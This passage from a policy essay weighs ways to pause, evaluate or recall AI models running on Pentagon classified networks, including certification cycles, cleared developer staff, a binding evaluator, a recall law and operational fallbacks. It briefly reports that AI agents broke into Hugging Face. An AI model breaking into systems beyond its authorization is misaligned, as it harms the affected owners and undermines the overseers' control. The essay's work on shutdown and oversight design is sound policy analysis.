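An authorizing official could do the same for a language model on a shorter cycle. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, Vincent reports, large contractors would have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon about their models was still accurate and complete. The official could renew the model's authorization only after receiving that certificate. A developer that had found a serious flaw would have to disclose it to sign honestly, so the official would know about it before deciding whether to renew. But a developer that found a flaw on the second day of a cycle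 might not disclose it for three months, unless it also had to report flaws sooner.

### Cleared staff from the developer

In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use," as Vincent describes it. Agreements like these could give some of a developer's employees with security clearances a written role in monitoring the model and shutting it off.

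In a modest version of the role, the employees might read the monitor's risk scores and the agent's logs, and could phone a government officer able to stop the model at any hour. A stronger version would let them pause the model for an hour while they reached that officer. Written permission to pause the model would remove most of the legal risk an engineer takes by stopping a government system alone.

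The permission may not be able to cover every shutdown. Toh notes that the fiscal 2026 law reserves decisions to fire missile defenses, including targeting and launch, for federal employees and the armed forces. If a company engineer paused a model and an interceptor didn't launch as a result, the engineer would arguably have made one of those decisions. Pausing a tool that summarizes reports would not raise this problem.

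The Pentagon would worry that the employees might tell their executives about operations, or stop the model because they disapproved of an operation. It could require a government officer to approve each pause, although that officer could then block a justified one. But these engineers seem at least as likely to be too slow to call a popular model dangerous, because they work beside the analysts every day and their company wants its contract renewed. The contract should therefore protect them if they raise a false alarm in good faith.

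### A government evaluator whose finding binds

An evaluator inside the government could settle the dispute over whether a warning was true without trusting the developer or the model's users. It could test the model after a notice or on its own initiative, and any model that failed would have to be shut down.

Congress has created part of such an office. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 law sets up a team to write mandatory assessment requirements for the Pentagon's AI models, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Lawfare reports that the department will use the resulting framework to assess all its major AI systems, including their "compliance with ethical principles." If those principles include the Pentagon's own principle that AI be governable, an assessor could ask for proof that someone can turn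 the model off.

An assessment doesn't stop a model by itself, but the Secretary could make it binding without a new law by ordering that no system may run a model that has failed it. The Secretary could also cancel the order or exempt a favorite system. An evaluator would be more independent if Congress required the Secretary to explain each exemption in writing to the armed services committees.

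The National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is one candidate, since Gillibrand's June bill would already send it developers' reports. Its staff also have the necessary clearances. However, the NSA answers to the Secretary and has used Anthropic's models, so the center would sometimes be judging a tool that its colleagues wanted to keep.

Companies could also misuse an evaluator against one another, and even an honest report may be open to dispute, as Amazon's was in June. An evaluator should therefore repeat a test itself before ruling, and show the developer the result.

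The intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon would need their own arrangement. The same law requires their heads to track how well AI models perform, including their safety and trustworthiness. But Toh calls this framework "threadbare" compared with Biden-era guidance, which called for evaluation by an independent reviewer. An agency that evaluates its own model uses its own estimates of L and C.

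The same law created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which could recommend an evaluator in its report, due by January 31, 2027. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before then.

### A recall law

Civil aviation shows how a recall law might work. An aircraft manufacturer must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can then forbid anyone to fly the affected aircraft until the owner fixes it. But the FAA's orders generally don't apply to military aircraft, and an AI recall law with the same gap wouldn't cover classified models.

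Two groups and a member of Congress want laws that move in this direction. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add rules on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He proposed this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for stronger safeguards in the fiscal 2027 defense bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

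None of these proposals would necessarily apply to a copy already running on a classified network. A proposal to halt deployment might only stop a company from releasing a model, and a proposal to contain AI might apply only to the laboratory that trains it. A recall law would need to make the agency stop using installed copies by a fixed deadline, and name an official who doesn't depend on the model.

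A government could abuse a recall power by calling a model defective when it objected to the company's politics. Such abuse is plausible, because Judge Lin found that officials had used a different statute to punish Anthropic for its criticism. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring test results and a quick review by a court that can see classified evidence.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that many of them plan to oversee AI companies more closely. But both of Gillibrand's bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless lawmakers pass them first, either on their own or as part of another bill. President Trump could still veto a recall bill passed by the new Congress.

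### If the model stops in the middle of an operation

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the model might stop just when soldiers need it. The America First Policy Institute argued in a court brief that private companies shouldn't be able to dictate the terms of war to the government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). But an outage can do harm no matter who orders it. If a command is using a model to sort incoming reports while it searches for a downed pilot, the pilot could die if the model is down for six hours.

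One response is to keep a tested replacement ready. In the earlier example, the agency kept the faulty model on because an outage would cost $1 million and the expected loss from running the model was $0.5 million. If a replacement cut the cost of the outage to $0.4 million, the agency would stop the model even if its other estimates stayed the same. Gillibrand's June bill would require fallback procedures before the Pentagon could approve AI for uses such as lethal targeting.

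The replacement may have the same flaw, especially if the same developer trained it in the same way. A model from another company is less likely to share the flaw, but it helps only if the agency has kept it connected and tested. According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA's March draft would have required contractors to offer the old and new versions of a model together for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. That overlap helps with an ordinary upgrade, but it is far too long if the old version is dangerous.

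The House Armed Services Committee draft is meant to make new models available on the Pentagon's main AI platforms within 30 days of public release. This could provide a replacement sooner but give testers less time to find its flaws.

Another option is to restrict the model instead of stopping it. Suppose taking away its tools would cost $0.1 million and prevent 60 percent of the expected loss. The agency would save $0.3 million by its own estimate, so it should agree to the restriction even though it rejects a full shutdown. This is the strongest argument for a contract that lists specific uses to suspend.

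A restriction works only if it addresses the flaw, and removing tools does little about slanted summaries. The two sides would also still disagree about the rest of the model's work. The agency would now expect leaving the model on to lose $0.2 million, while the developer would expect it to lose $2 million. A full shutdown would cost another $0.9 million, so the developer would still want one and the agency would still refuse.

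The Pentagon might also accept a shutdown right more readily if a government official held it. Gillibrand's June bill would assign each high-risk use a responsible decision-maker with the "authority and practical ability" to pause or end that use. This would address the complaint about private companies, but it may return the decision to someone who puts L at only five times C.

A compromise would let the commander postpone a shutdown for 24 hours by signing a statement that lives depended on the model. This would cover a rescue or a single raid. In a long war, the commander could sign a new statement every day, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of postponements.
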